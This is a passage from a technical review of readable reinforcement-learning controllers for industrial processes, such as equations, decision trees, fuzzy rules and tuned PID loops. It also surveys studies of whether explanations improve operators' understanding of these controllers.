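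Simulating a frozen policy has an advantage over showing an MPC plan when operators want to predict the controller's next moves. MPC recalculates its plan after every move, so the later moves on the operator's screen can change even if nothing unexpected happens. The simulation uses the same network that will make the later decisions, so its forecast of the policy's moves will be accurate if the simulator and the assumed disturbances are accurate.

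A learned policy can also work with a model that does influence its actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a shield, a program that uses a model of the process to block actions with too high a risk of breaking a safety rule. When the shield blocks an action, a small decision tree explains why by showing that the risk would exceed the limit even if the safest possible actions followed. This gives the operator a stronger statement than an ordinary simulated future, which assumes that the policy carries on as usual. The forecast is also the reason the action was blocked. If the model is wrong, however, the shield may block a safe action or allow a dangerous one, and its explanation will contain the same error.

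## Learning controllers that people can read

Engineers can limit training to policies that people can read, such as short equations, small sets of rules, PID controllers or operating recipes, rather than train a neural policy and explain it afterwards. This restriction may exclude the best policies, and an operator may still not understand a formula that an engineer can read.

### Equations found by genetic programming

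Genetic programming searches for a formula by a process modelled on evolution. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, used it to find control policies from recorded data, without experimenting on the plant. They had machines such as gas turbines in mind, where expert-designed controllers already handle safety and stability, but people set the higher-level strategy from experience. The method works as follows:

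1. Engineers collect records of the state of the process, the action taken and what followed. The actions in the records must vary enough to show their effects.
2. They train neural networks on the records to predict the next state. These networks serve as the simulator.
3. The program creates up to 1,000 random equations from measurements, constants, arithmetic, comparisons, "if" statements and a few functions such as the absolute value.
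4. It runs each equation as the controller in the simulator, from a fixed set of starting states, and adds up the reward.
5. It builds the next generation. To make 45 per cent of the new equations, it takes pairs of good ones and swaps parts between them. The rest are unchanged copies (5 per cent), simplified versions (10), versions with slightly different constants (10) and new random equations (30).
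6. After 1,000 generations, it returns the best equation it has found at each level of complexity.

The heated tank shows why swapping parts between equations can help. One equation might depend only on the inlet temperature, $280 + 7\,(20 - T^{\mathrm{in}})$, and another only on the tank temperature, $280 + 20\,(60 - T)$. If the program replaces the 280 in the first equation with the second equation, it gets the complete rule from earlier sections.

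The program measures an equation's complexity by adding up the weights of its parts. Each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication has a weight of 1, a division 2, an absolute value or a logical "and" 4, and an "if" 5. The complete tank rule scores 13. Engineers can change these weights if, for example, they find "if" statements easier to read than divisions.

The engineer therefore receives a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, instead of a single policy. Each point on the curve is the best equation at a given complexity, and the engineer can choose the point beyond which extra terms improve performance little.

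Hein and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in the second, a cart must balance a pole. The third, the industrial benchmark, is an artificial process designed to be as difficult to control as real industrial ones. It has three controls, delayed and random effects, and a conflict between saving fuel and limiting wear. Because its instruments measure only part of the state, the policy can use the last 30 readings of six quantities, or 180 inputs.

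| Task | Neural policy's complexity | Neural policy's penalty | Equations' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 1,581 | 41.0 | 41.8 (median) from complexity 5 |
| Cart and pole | 2,471 | 27.1 | 27.5 or less (median) from complexity 13 |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | 165.5 | Median worse, best run slightly better |

These penalties come from the learned simulator, where the neural policy usually did a little better. But when Hein and colleagues ran the policies on the original benchmark programs, equations of complexity 11 or more typically outperformed the neural policy on the cart and pole and the industrial benchmark.

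The simplest equation for the car had a complexity of 1 and pushed the car in whatever direction it was already moving. This always got the car up the hill, though more slowly than longer equations did. The policy is easy to remember and understand, since each push adds to the swing.

For the cart and pole, ten independent searches found equations that used the same variables in very similar proportions. This gives an engineer some reason to believe the equations reflect the task rather than an accident of the search.

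### Searching directly and copying a network

Engineers can also train a neural policy first and then look for an equation that reproduces its actions. Finding a formula that fits data in this way is called symbolic regression. The two approaches choose from the same set $\Pi$ of simple equations but optimise different things:

$$\text{direct search: } \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(s_i,\pi) \qquad\quad \text{copying: } \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\pi(s_i)-\pi_{\text{neural}}(s_i)\big|$$

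Here $R(s_i,\pi)$ is the total reward from starting state $s_i$.

Suppose one copy of the tank's neural policy always gives 10 kW too little heat, while another matches the policy exactly in 98 per cent of states but gives 300 kW too much in the rest. The second copy has the lower average error, at 6 kW rather than 10 kW, but it might overheat the tank, whereas the first leaves it only 0.4 °C too cool. A direct search would run both copies in the simulator, which would reveal this difference if the runs reached the rare states where the second copy fails.

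Copying also rules out good policies that work differently from the network. If the network balances the pole with abrupt pushes, a smooth equation that balances it equally well is a poor copy.

Hein and colleagues compared direct search with copying, and gave copying populations ten times as large. Copying did nearly as well as direct search on the car, but worse and less consistently on the cart and pole. On the industrial benchmark, the copies failed completely. The researchers had fitted a separate equation for each of the three controls, which may have made the failure worse because nothing ensured that the three equations would work well together.

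### A reactor controller in one line

Genetic programming has also produced a controller for a chemical reactor, though only in simulation. In *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, Hein and Labisch (2021) used a stirred reactor that Siemens supplies as a template for its plant control system. The reaction gives off heat, so a PID loop has to heat the reactor at first and cool it later. They kept this loop and searched for an equation that continually adjusts its setpoint.

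They recorded 100 simulated batches, each with one change of setpoint, and trained a neural network on them as the simulator. The search ran for 100 generations of 500 equations. Equations of complexity 10 or more seemed to bring no significant improvement, and after discussion with process experts they chose one of complexity 9. They published it in rescaled units, but in kelvin and rearranged it says

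$$T_{\text{PID}} = S + (S - T) - (T - T_{30}) - 6.5$$

where $S$ is the temperature the operator wants, $T$ is the present temperature and $T_{30}$ is the temperature 30 seconds ago. The PID setpoint is therefore the wanted temperature, plus the present shortfall, minus the rise over the last 30 seconds, minus a constant 6.5 K. The result must stay between 352 and 365 K.

Compared with the PID loop alone, the equation reduced the deviation from the wanted temperature by 33.5 per cent at 358 K, 37.7 per cent at 362 K and 30.1 per cent at 365 K. At 352 K the reduction was only 0.3 per cent, because the equation couldn't set the PID loop any lower. The other three improvements are large, but Hein and Labisch tested only one batch at each temperature and didn't test a neural policy. They also didn't report whether retuning the PID loop would have achieved as much.

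Because of the 6.5 K constant, the equation gives the PID loop a setpoint 6.5 K too low even when the reactor is steady at the wanted temperature. If the PID loop had enough time to reach its setpoint, the reactor would settle about 3.2 K below the wanted temperature. This may do no harm in a short batch where the reaction keeps supplying heat, but an engineer should check it before using the equation on a longer process. This problem can be found by working through the equation by hand, whereas finding it in a neural policy would probably take a long simulation.

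The equation also fits into a few lines of the control system's own programming language. If the offset causes trouble, the engineer can change that one number.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements that ends in an action. For the tank, a tree might give 315 kW if the inlet is below 17.5 °C and 280 kW otherwise. Engineers usually get such a tree by copying a neural policy.

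A simple copy learns from states the network visited. Once installed, it makes small errors that take the plant to states the network never reached. The copy has no examples from those states, so its next errors may be larger.

In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, an algorithm that addresses this problem. It lets the tree control the simulated process, records the states the tree reaches, asks the network what it would have done in them, and trains a new tree on all the examples. It repeats this several times and gives each state the weight

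$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference in expected reward between the network's action and the worst one. If the wrong choice for a compressor costs 0.1 in a quiet state and 10 when the pressure is almost too low, the second state counts 100 times as much. Bastani and colleagues could then prove mathematical properties of some trees, such as stability on the cart and pole. A safety assessor would value such a proof more than any explanation of a single action.

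A tree's fidelity to the network depends on the operating conditions under which engineers measure it. If a tree gives the same action as the network in 990 of 1,000 recorded minutes, its fidelity is 99 per cent. But if the other ten minutes were the only upset in the record, its fidelity during upsets is zero. This is a serious fault in a tree that engineers use only to explain the network. A tree that they install as the controller has to handle upsets well, whether or not it agrees with the network.

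Engineers can also read from a tree what it does outside the copied data. If the inlet thermometer breaks and reads 5 °C, the small tank tree gives 315 kW, as it does for any reading below 17.5 °C. The correct value is 280 kW, so the tree is wrong, but much closer than the tank equation, which at first gives 385 kW.

The disadvantage of a tree is that its output moves in steps. If the inlet temperature drifts back and forth across 17.5 °C, the heat keeps jumping by 35 kW. More questions make the steps smaller, but a tree with ten questions before each action can have 1,024 endings. An operator could still follow one path through a tree that size but couldn't learn all of it.

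### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy rules avoid the jumps by blending several actions. Suppose one rule says "if the tank is near 55 °C, give 380 kW" and another says "if the tank is near 65 °C, give 180 kW". At 60 °C both rules apply equally, so the controller gives the average, 280 kW. If "near" is defined by a bell-shaped curve 5 °C wide, the controller gives the first rule a weight of 69 per cent at 58 °C and the second 31 per cent. It then supplies 318 kW, almost the same as the 320 kW from the tank equation.

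A program can learn such rules without copying a network. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, used particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. The program adjusted the centre and width of each "near" and the action of each rule. Two rules were enough to balance the pole.

By default, each rule includes every input. With the cart and pole's four inputs, a rule contains nine numbers. With the industrial benchmark's 180 inputs, it would contain 361, too many to be readable. Hein and colleagues therefore also used genetic programming to select the inputs for each rule.

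### Reinforcement learning that tunes a PID controller

Engineers can keep the PID law, which plants already rely on heavily, and let RL choose only its settings. In a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, cited by Hein and colleagues, 97 per cent of regulatory controllers had a PID structure.

The program has only a few settings to search. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) uses simple random search, which tries small random changes to the settings and moves towards those that improve control. In *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design* (2022), Jesawada, Yerudkar and colleagues first learn a more complex policy and then convert it into PID settings, which they test on a simulated cart and pole.

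Some settings make a process unstable, so trying them is dangerous. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, protect the process with a cautious PID controller known to be stable. The RL program chooses three settings, which stay fixed during a 200-second test. If the accumulated squared error exceeds a threshold based on the cautious controller's score, that controller takes over for the rest of the test. The program also learns from the poor score to avoid similar settings.

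On a simple simulated process with a 10-second delay, the settings the program found gave a smaller tracking error than those from three classical tuning methods. When Lakhani and colleagues slowly raised the process gain from 0.3 to 0.5, performance fell and then recovered as the program found new settings. A conventional controller that adjusted its settings according to the measured gain did better during the change, but the gain often can't be measured in plants.

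The training took about 2,000 tests. Even on this fast process, that is more than four and a half days of continuous setpoint changes, so most plants would have to train in a simulator. Training produces three ordinary numbers, and operators can keep the mental model they already have of a PID loop.

That advantage shrinks if the settings keep changing. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) puts a PID controller inside a neural policy. The network continually adjusts the settings, and the PID law calculates the action. The paper reports better setpoint tracking than a fixed PID controller or standard deep RL, particularly in operating regions outside the training data. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) also adapts the settings, in a noisy simulation of two connected tanks.

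An operator can read the current settings of such a controller but not the rule that changes them. If the tank is 1.5 °C too cold and the gain is 20 kW per degree, the proportional term adds 30 kW. If the network then doubles the gain, the same error adds 60 kW. A display could show the settings as trends, and engineers could restrict them to a narrow range. Lakhani and colleagues warn that switching settings quickly can make a process unstable, which is one reason they keep the settings fixed during each test.

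### Learned operating recipes

Many plants make products in batches from a recipe, a sequence of steps with numbers in it. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, published in November 2025, Brandner and Lucia keep the steps and use RL to choose the numbers. Their recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 numbers. In the first phase, for example, the numbers determine how quickly to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how to set the temperature controller, and how much material must be in the reactor before the next phase begins.

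A neural network chooses the numbers one at a time, based on the state of the reactor, the numbers already chosen and the current step. Once the network has set all the numbers for a phase, the plant runs that phase with ordinary controllers. The network then receives the reactor's new state and chooses the numbers for the next phase.

Brandner and Lucia tested the learned recipes on 50 batches with different starting conditions. They were on average more than an hour faster than a fixed recipe with reasonable values, and they violated no limits. A nonlinear MPC with a perfect model was faster still. For comparison, the researchers trained 288 policies that controlled the reactor directly. Only 58 of them finished all 50 batches within five hours each, and only two of those violated limits in fewer than 5 per cent of the recorded states. The better of the two violated limits in 1.54 per cent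 of states and was slower than the fixed recipe.

Fixing the recipe's structure made learning easier. Training had largely converged after 40,000 iterations. If each iteration is one choice of a number, that is almost 2,900 batches, which is few for RL but far too many to run on a real reactor. The method therefore still depends on a good simulator.

Although the network's reasons for choosing the 14 numbers remain hidden, an operator can read the plan for a whole phase before it starts, compare it with earlier batches and object to a strange number. Engineers can also limit each number to a range they have approved, as Brandner and Lucia suggest.

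### Does readability cost performance?

A readable policy need not perform worse than a neural one, although people often assume it must. With a perfect simulator and perfect training, a neural policy should do at least as well because it can represent far more strategies. In practice, the simulator contains errors that a flexible policy may learn to exploit, and a simple equation is less able to do so.

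The 2020 comparison by Hein and colleagues tests both claims on the simulated cart and pole. All the methods used the same 10,000 recorded steps. Lower penalties are better. Each figure is an average of ten runs, except those for the two classical controllers, which people designed once. The figures aren't comparable with the 2017 penalties, probably because the starting states differed.

| Controller | Penalty in the learned simulator | Penalty on the benchmark |
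|---|---|---|
| Equation (genetic programming) | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Fuzzy rules (particle swarm) | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy rules (genetic programming) | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Neural policy (particle swarm) | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Neural value function, best version selected | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Repeated planning with the learned simulator | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Linear quadratic regulator (classical) | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID (classical) | 2.03 | 3.04 |

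On this task, making policies readable did not reduce performance, and even very short policies were good enough. A linear equation with four terms scored 2.73 on the benchmark, and two fuzzy rules scored 2.72. A simpler pair of rules, which used only three of the four inputs, did worse, scoring 3.30.

The evidence that simple forms cope better with simulator errors is weaker. From the simulator to the benchmark, the penalty rose by 54 per cent for both the neural policy and the fuzzy rules from genetic programming, and by 44 per cent for the equation. It rose most for planning, where it more than tripled. Planning works like MPC with a neural model and searches for the best actions afresh at every step, so it has the most freedom to exploit the model's errors. That freedom seems to explain these results better than whether a policy is neural.

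The 2017 results on the industrial benchmark support simple equations more strongly. However, Hein and colleagues trained the neural policy on a single learned simulator. Training on several slightly different simulators, a common way to stop a policy from exploiting the errors of any one of them, might have helped it match the equations. The same group at Siemens developed the readable methods and ran both comparisons, and it didn't include the newer deep RL algorithms that Brandner and Lucia used. A readable policy would be a reasonable first thing to try on a small control problem, but these results don't show that one would be good enough for a whole refinery unit.

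### When a readable policy stops being readable

Hein and colleagues also tested the equation method on a real cart and pole built from cheap parts. A person drove the cart with a game pad to produce about 17,000 samples, and the program could choose among 50 inputs from the last ten time steps. The first equation they tried balanced the pole:

$$a = 25\,\varphi_0 + x_7 + v_1 - \frac{\varphi_9}{\omega_8 + 0.65}$$

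Here $\varphi$ is the angle of the pole and $\omega$ its turning speed, $x$ is the position of the cart and $v$ its speed, and the subscripts give how many time steps ago each reading was taken. Hein and colleagues reported no score and tested no neural policy on this equipment, so their experiment shows only that the method can work outside a simulation.

By the count described earlier, this equation has a complexity of 14, only one more than the tank rule. Yet the tank rule is much easier to understand, because each of its terms has a physical reason, while it is hard to say why the controller should divide an old angle by an old speed. A less readable version of the same policy can even have a lower complexity. Multiplying out the tank rule gives $1620 - 7\,T^{\mathrm{in}} - 20\,T$, which reduces its complexity from 13 to 9 but no longer shows the normal heat and the two normal temperatures.

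An equation with no obvious physical meaning can still be easier to check than a network. The division in the cart's equation produces a huge number if the old speed is close to −0.65. An engineer can see this immediately and check whether the pole ever moves at that speed.

Limits make readable policies grow quickly. On the paper machine, MPC with equal weights sets the extra steam in section 4 according to one formula while section 5 has room, and another once section 5 reaches its limit:

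$$u_4 = d_{\text{size}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad u_4 = 0.8\,d_{\text{size}} + 0.4\,d_{\text{reel}} - 0.2$$

where $d_{\text{size}}$ and $d_{\text{reel}}$ are the moisture errors before any correction. With ten limits that may or may not be active, there could be up to 1,024 such formulas. A readable policy would have to leave most of them out. An MPC can store the model and the ten limits instead, which is a much shorter description, though the operator then can't work out the moves by hand.

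For large units with many limits, searching for a readable process model may therefore be better than searching for a readable policy. Lawrence and colleagues see significant scope for symbolic regression to build models that combine physical knowledge with data. An engineer could correct such a model directly, and the controller would still produce a forecast.

### Readable to an engineer and readable to an operator

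None of these studies measured whether anyone understood the policies. In the 2020 paper, Hein and colleagues acknowledge that they first declare a type of policy interpretable and then search for policies of that type. Process experts helped to choose the reactor equation, which suggests that engineers can work with such equations but is little evidence that an operator could do so during a night shift.

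Suppose the operator of that reactor wants 358 K. The reactor is at 356 K and has warmed by 4 K in the last 30 seconds. The equation gives 349.5 K, so the PID setpoint drops to its minimum of 352 K while the reactor is still too cold. An engineer with the equation can easily explain that the setpoint drops because the reactor is heating fast enough to overshoot. An operator who sees only a setpoint of 352 on the screen may think someone has entered the wrong number.

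The display could show the terms separately: 2 K for the shortfall, −4 K for the rapid rise and −6.5 K for the constant. Unlike SHAP values, these numbers need no background data or approximation, because they are the terms the controller adds. The operator can then learn from experience that a rapid rise lowers the setpoint, and start to predict the change. This works well for sums of a few terms, but much less well for the cart's equation, which includes a division.

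Operators will probably find recipes and fixed PID settings easiest, since they already work with both. Even a short new equation requires training. If engineers later repeat the search with new data, they can compare the old and new equations directly to see what changed, which they can't do with two neural policies. But the new equation may use different measurements, and operators would then need retraining.

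## Whether explanations improve people's mental models

An accurate explanation can still fail to improve an operator's understanding of a controller. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare what people know about the controller with and without the explanation. They have done this mostly with students, and the results depend a lot on how they measure understanding.

### Measuring a mental model

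The most direct way to test a person's mental model is to show them a situation and ask what the controller will do next. But raw scores can mislead. If the heated tank's controller leaves the steam unchanged in 80 of 100 minutes, someone who always answers "no change" scores 80 per cent without knowing anything about the controller. The test therefore needs plenty of situations in which the controller makes a change. It also needs a comparison group that saw no explanation.

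Researchers can also ask people to describe the controller's rule in their own words and score the answers against a list of correct points. This reveals misconceptions that a prediction test misses, because people can pick the right action for the wrong reason. However, this method disadvantages people who know from experience how a controller behaves but can't put it into words.

Another test is whether people can tell sound controllers from faulty ones. The score has to include false alarms, since someone who distrusts every controller will catch every faulty one.

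In a simulator, researchers can let a controller fail and record when the person takes over. Timing matters because the process keeps changing until then. If a faulty controller sends the full 500 kW to the heated tank, the water reaches about 73 °C after five minutes and 80 °C after ten. A slow takeover doesn't always mean a poor mental model, because the person may have been looking at another screen.

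To test whether people's reliance matches the controller's performance, researchers have to measure how often people accept its good moves and its bad moves separately. If an explanation raises acceptance from 80 to 95 per cent for both kinds of move, people rely on the controller more but are no better at telling its good moves from its bad ones.

None of these tests can be scored without people. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues turned their list of obstacles to real-world RL into a benchmark but left out explainability because it is hard to measure objectively. Developers can therefore improve their scores on that benchmark without making a policy easier to understand.

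### Satisfaction and stated trust

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than testing whether it improved their mental models. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, reprints a widely used questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues. People rate their agreement with nine statements, for example that the explanation was useful, complete and easy to understand.

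Someone who has read a clear but false explanation could agree with all nine items. People also can't judge whether an explanation is complete unless they already know what it should contain. Hoffman and colleagues only hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations lead to good mental models.

The EXPLAIN Project also found that operators often don't distinguish between an AI model and the separate software that explains it. Their ratings of an explanation may therefore reflect the quality of the model's forecasts rather than the usefulness of the explanation.

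Stated trust can also be a misleading measure of an explanation's quality, because a good explanation should lower the operator's trust when the controller is failing. A study that treats higher trust as better would count that explanation as a failure.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 124 people tried to understand a trained agent that played a simple strategy game. The agent controlled an armoured vehicle on a map with four quadrants and chose what to attack at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage. The participants came from a university, but none studied computer science or had taken a course in AI.

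The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 30. One group saw only the game. Another also saw saliency maps, which the software made by changing one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much the agent's predicted reward moved. A third group saw the game with reward bars, a chart that split the reward for each possible action into six components. The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

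At every decision, participants first predicted the agent's target and gave their reasons, then saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it. After all 14 decisions, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions on four main points: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw none. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 on a scale where a description containing all four points scores 100, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation.

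Participants also learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it changed its behaviour when it was close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Reward bars helped some people find a fault. The agent greatly overestimated how much damage it would do to its own side, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training and its predictions still included those attacks. Only eight participants noticed, all of them among the roughly 60 who had seen the bars. Most of those 60 missed the fault even though it was visible on their screens.

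The results for prediction were less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group clearly improved over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations predicted this. Another, who had both, tried to weigh the agent's own health, who was friend or enemy, and which enemies were healthiest, and predicted wrongly.

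Reward bars did help people predict one of the agent's odder habits. The agent ignored enemy vehicles, even when they threatened a friend, unless there was nothing else to attack. Most people expected it to defend the friend. Of the 19 who correctly predicted one such decision, 13 had seen the bars. This is probably because none of the six reward components gave points for hitting a vehicle, so anyone who studied the bars could see that the agent gained nothing by attacking one.

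People who saw the bars also reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps, by 0.54 standard deviations. People with both explanations felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the bars and the saliency maps would predict. They also had four rows of saliency maps to look at, while the saliency group had one, so some of the extra load may come from the amount of information rather than from combining the two explanations.

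For a control room, the most important result is that explanations affected describing and predicting differently. Operators mainly need to predict, and the fullest explanation sometimes made people's predictions worse.

### Causal explanations, and what games can't show

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations, which trace an action through its effects to the reward, on a different strategy game, StarCraft 2. They surveyed 120 people online and measured prediction, satisfaction and trust. The causal explanations did significantly better than the alternatives.

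The prediction tasks in the two studies differed. Anderson and colleagues point out that their participants could choose any object on the map, whereas the StarCraft survey offered a few possible actions. Recognising the right answer in a short list is easier than producing it, so the easier test may partly explain the better result for causal explanations. A fair comparison would test causal explanations and reward bars in the same game with the same questions.

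Neither result is much help in estimating how much operators would benefit. Participants who have just learned a game know almost nothing about it, so they can learn both the rules and the agent's strategy from an explanation. An operator with ten years on a unit already knows the process and has firm expectations about a controller. The operator has less to learn from an explanation, but may have to give up a wrong belief that has worked well for years.

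The games also leave out much of what makes supervision difficult. Anderson and colleagues' game stopped at each decision and gave people at least eight minutes to think. One map showed everything that mattered, and the result of an attack appeared immediately. A plant keeps running while the operator reads, and the effect of a control action may take hours to appear. The participants also couldn't overrule the agent, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people intervene at the right moment.

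The extra mental demand seems more likely to carry over to operators, because they have less time and more to watch than the students did. Operators may cope better because they know what the variables mean, but that needs testing.

### Decision support in a simulated control room

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic experiment, which used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Forty-eight volunteers dealt with three upsets. Most were students, and a majority were taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. Twenty-five had help from a decision-support system, and the other 23 used on-screen procedures without it.

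The system identified the likely fault and recommended actions, but the participants made every change themselves. The study therefore did not test how people supervise a controller that moves the valves on its own.

Most of the advice came from an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that connects possible faults, physical quantities, actions and the losses from bad outcomes. The researchers built it largely from the plant's physical equations. It modelled the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and chose the actions with the best expected result.

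To find faults, the system looked for readings that don't belong together. For readings $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$, it calculated

$$\text{conf}=\log\frac{P(\varepsilon_1)\,P(\varepsilon_2)\cdots P(\varepsilon_n)}{P(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots,\varepsilon_n)}$$

A positive value indicates a conflict. Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic 95 per cent of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 2 per cent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 1.9 per cent of the time. If the diagram gives that combination a probability of 0.1 per cent, the ratio of 1.9 to 0.1 is 19, and its logarithm is positive. The system then looks for a fault, such as a failed control valve, that would make the combination unsurprising.

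RL had a small role. The diagram gave a range, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and a neural policy then chose an exact value, such as 5.6. The system ignored any value outside the range. This is a sensible way to use a policy that nobody can read, because the readable diagram limits how wrong the policy's values can be.

In the first upset, a tank's automatic pressure control failed and participants had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump power while it started. The third was a cooling fault that only a field operator could repair, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

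The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on six kinds of demand. They also measured situation awareness, which is how well people know the plant's current state and what is likely to happen next. Participants answered questions about the plant during each upset and rated their own awareness afterward.

| Measure | Group with the system, compared with the group without |
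|---|---|
| Performance in the first and second upsets | Better |
| Performance in the third upset | No significant difference |
| Overall workload | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower |
| Situation awareness, rated by participants | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness, from questions during the upset | Lower |

Only one of the six kinds of demand, frustration, fell, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as reduced workload. The lower heart rate they also cite was borderline significant in one statistical test and not significant in another, and they didn't adjust for differences between individuals.

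The fall in situation awareness is more worrying. People with the system solved two of the upsets faster but knew less about the state of the plant. Their own ratings didn't show this, so they may not have noticed it, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the system's advice, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better.

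That explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers had designed the system for these three upsets, so the results can't show whether people would have followed its advice when it was wrong. Also, no group received the same recommendations without the fault diagnosis, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explaining the advice from the effect of giving it.

A second paper from the same team makes the result on awareness less certain. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) covers 47 participants and appears to be based on the same experiment. The team reports increased situational awareness in the abstract but warns in the introduction that the system may reduce it and encourage over-reliance. Until another group repeats the experiment, it is reasonable to treat the drop in awareness as a serious possibility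 and the faster responses as better established.

### What operators asked for

The EXPLAIN project ran from 2022 to 2025 with partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its researchers worked with operators at real plants and studied AI models that forecast process values, detect unusual behaviour or inspect images. None of the main uses in the project's guidebook is an RL controller, but the operators' reactions to forecasts and explanations are still relevant.

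The guidebook recommends a cycle of field studies, prototypes and tests with end users, preferably at the plant. It advises developers to turn requirements into questions users would ask, such as how the current situation compares with a similar past one. It also suggests combining surveys and interviews with realistic tasks, because watching people work reveals problems they don't report. Researchers have to keep these sessions focused on the AI, since operators tend to start discussing the process instead.

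Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, followed a similar cycle at a pulp mill. The mill cooks wood chips with chemicals to remove lignin, the substance that holds the fibres together. Operators try to keep a steady amount of lignin in the pulp, measured by the kappa number. Their adjustments usually take hours to show an effect, so a reliable forecast would help them. The mill had already tried a forecasting tool that came with explanations, without success.

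Twelve operators took part in participatory design, in which future users help to shape a product. The researchers interviewed five of them in the control room, held workshops with six, and tested the resulting prototype with three who were new to it. In the workshops, operators could change the proposed screens, add their own ideas and remove what they didn't want.

The operators were impatient with anything that helped only the AI. They expected to tire of rating its predictions and disliked the idea of competing for points. They wanted short, direct communication, an overview of the sensors the model used, and above all a forecast they could experiment with. One operator explained the appeal of such a forecast by saying that "today we guess a lot". In the final design, an operator drags a planned action or an outside influence, such as wet wood chips, onto the forecast and sees how the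 kappa number would change.

This request fits what operators need from a mental model because it connects an action they might take with its result. It also avoids the main weakness of lists that show how much each input contributed to a decision. According to the EXPLAIN Project, such lists often rest on correlations, whereas operators think about which variable affects which.

The two can conflict in the pulp mill. Adding alkali lowers the kappa number by removing more lignin. But if operators add extra alkali whenever the wood is hard to pulp, and not quite enough to compensate, high alkali will go with a high kappa number in the mill's records. A forecasting model trained on those records may use alkali as a sign of difficult wood, and its explanation will then attribute the high forecast to the high alkali. This may describe the model correctly, but an operator will take it to mean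 that alkali raises the kappa number and conclude that the model is wrong.

A what-if display doesn't remove this danger. If it runs on the same model, an operator who tries a little more alkali in the display may see the predicted kappa number go up, and might then reduce the alkali when the pulp needs more. Hashmati and colleagues tested a design prototype with hypothetical situations. Operators liked the idea, but the study didn't establish that the display's answers would be right. Before a plant installs such a display, engineers should compare its answers with what happens when they deliberately change the process.

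The EXPLAIN researchers consider it important to show forecast uncertainty, but they found that some operators didn't understand the shaded band that represented it. Operators liked seeing how colleagues had handled a similar situation, but found it confusing when the display drew the old trend over the present one.

Several related studies also tested prototypes with operators. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts accompanied by explanations on site with control-room operators in copper mining and paper making. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), operators preferred a combination of counterfactual explanations and feature importance to either one alone. This preference doesn't show that the combination improved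 their understanding, and in Anderson and colleagues' game, the people given that study's combined explanation sometimes made the least accurate predictions.

These studies are good evidence of what operators will be willing to use, but weaker evidence about their understanding, because they rely mainly on interviews, comments and small numbers of people. The tools are also at an early stage. ITEA, the research programme that included the project, reports that a partner has launched a commercial vibration-monitoring product, but describes the operator-support tool as a prototype.

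### When explanations make people accept bad advice

Explanations can persuade people as well as inform them. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a control room, this would mean that operators took over from the controller less often, whether or not a takeover was needed.

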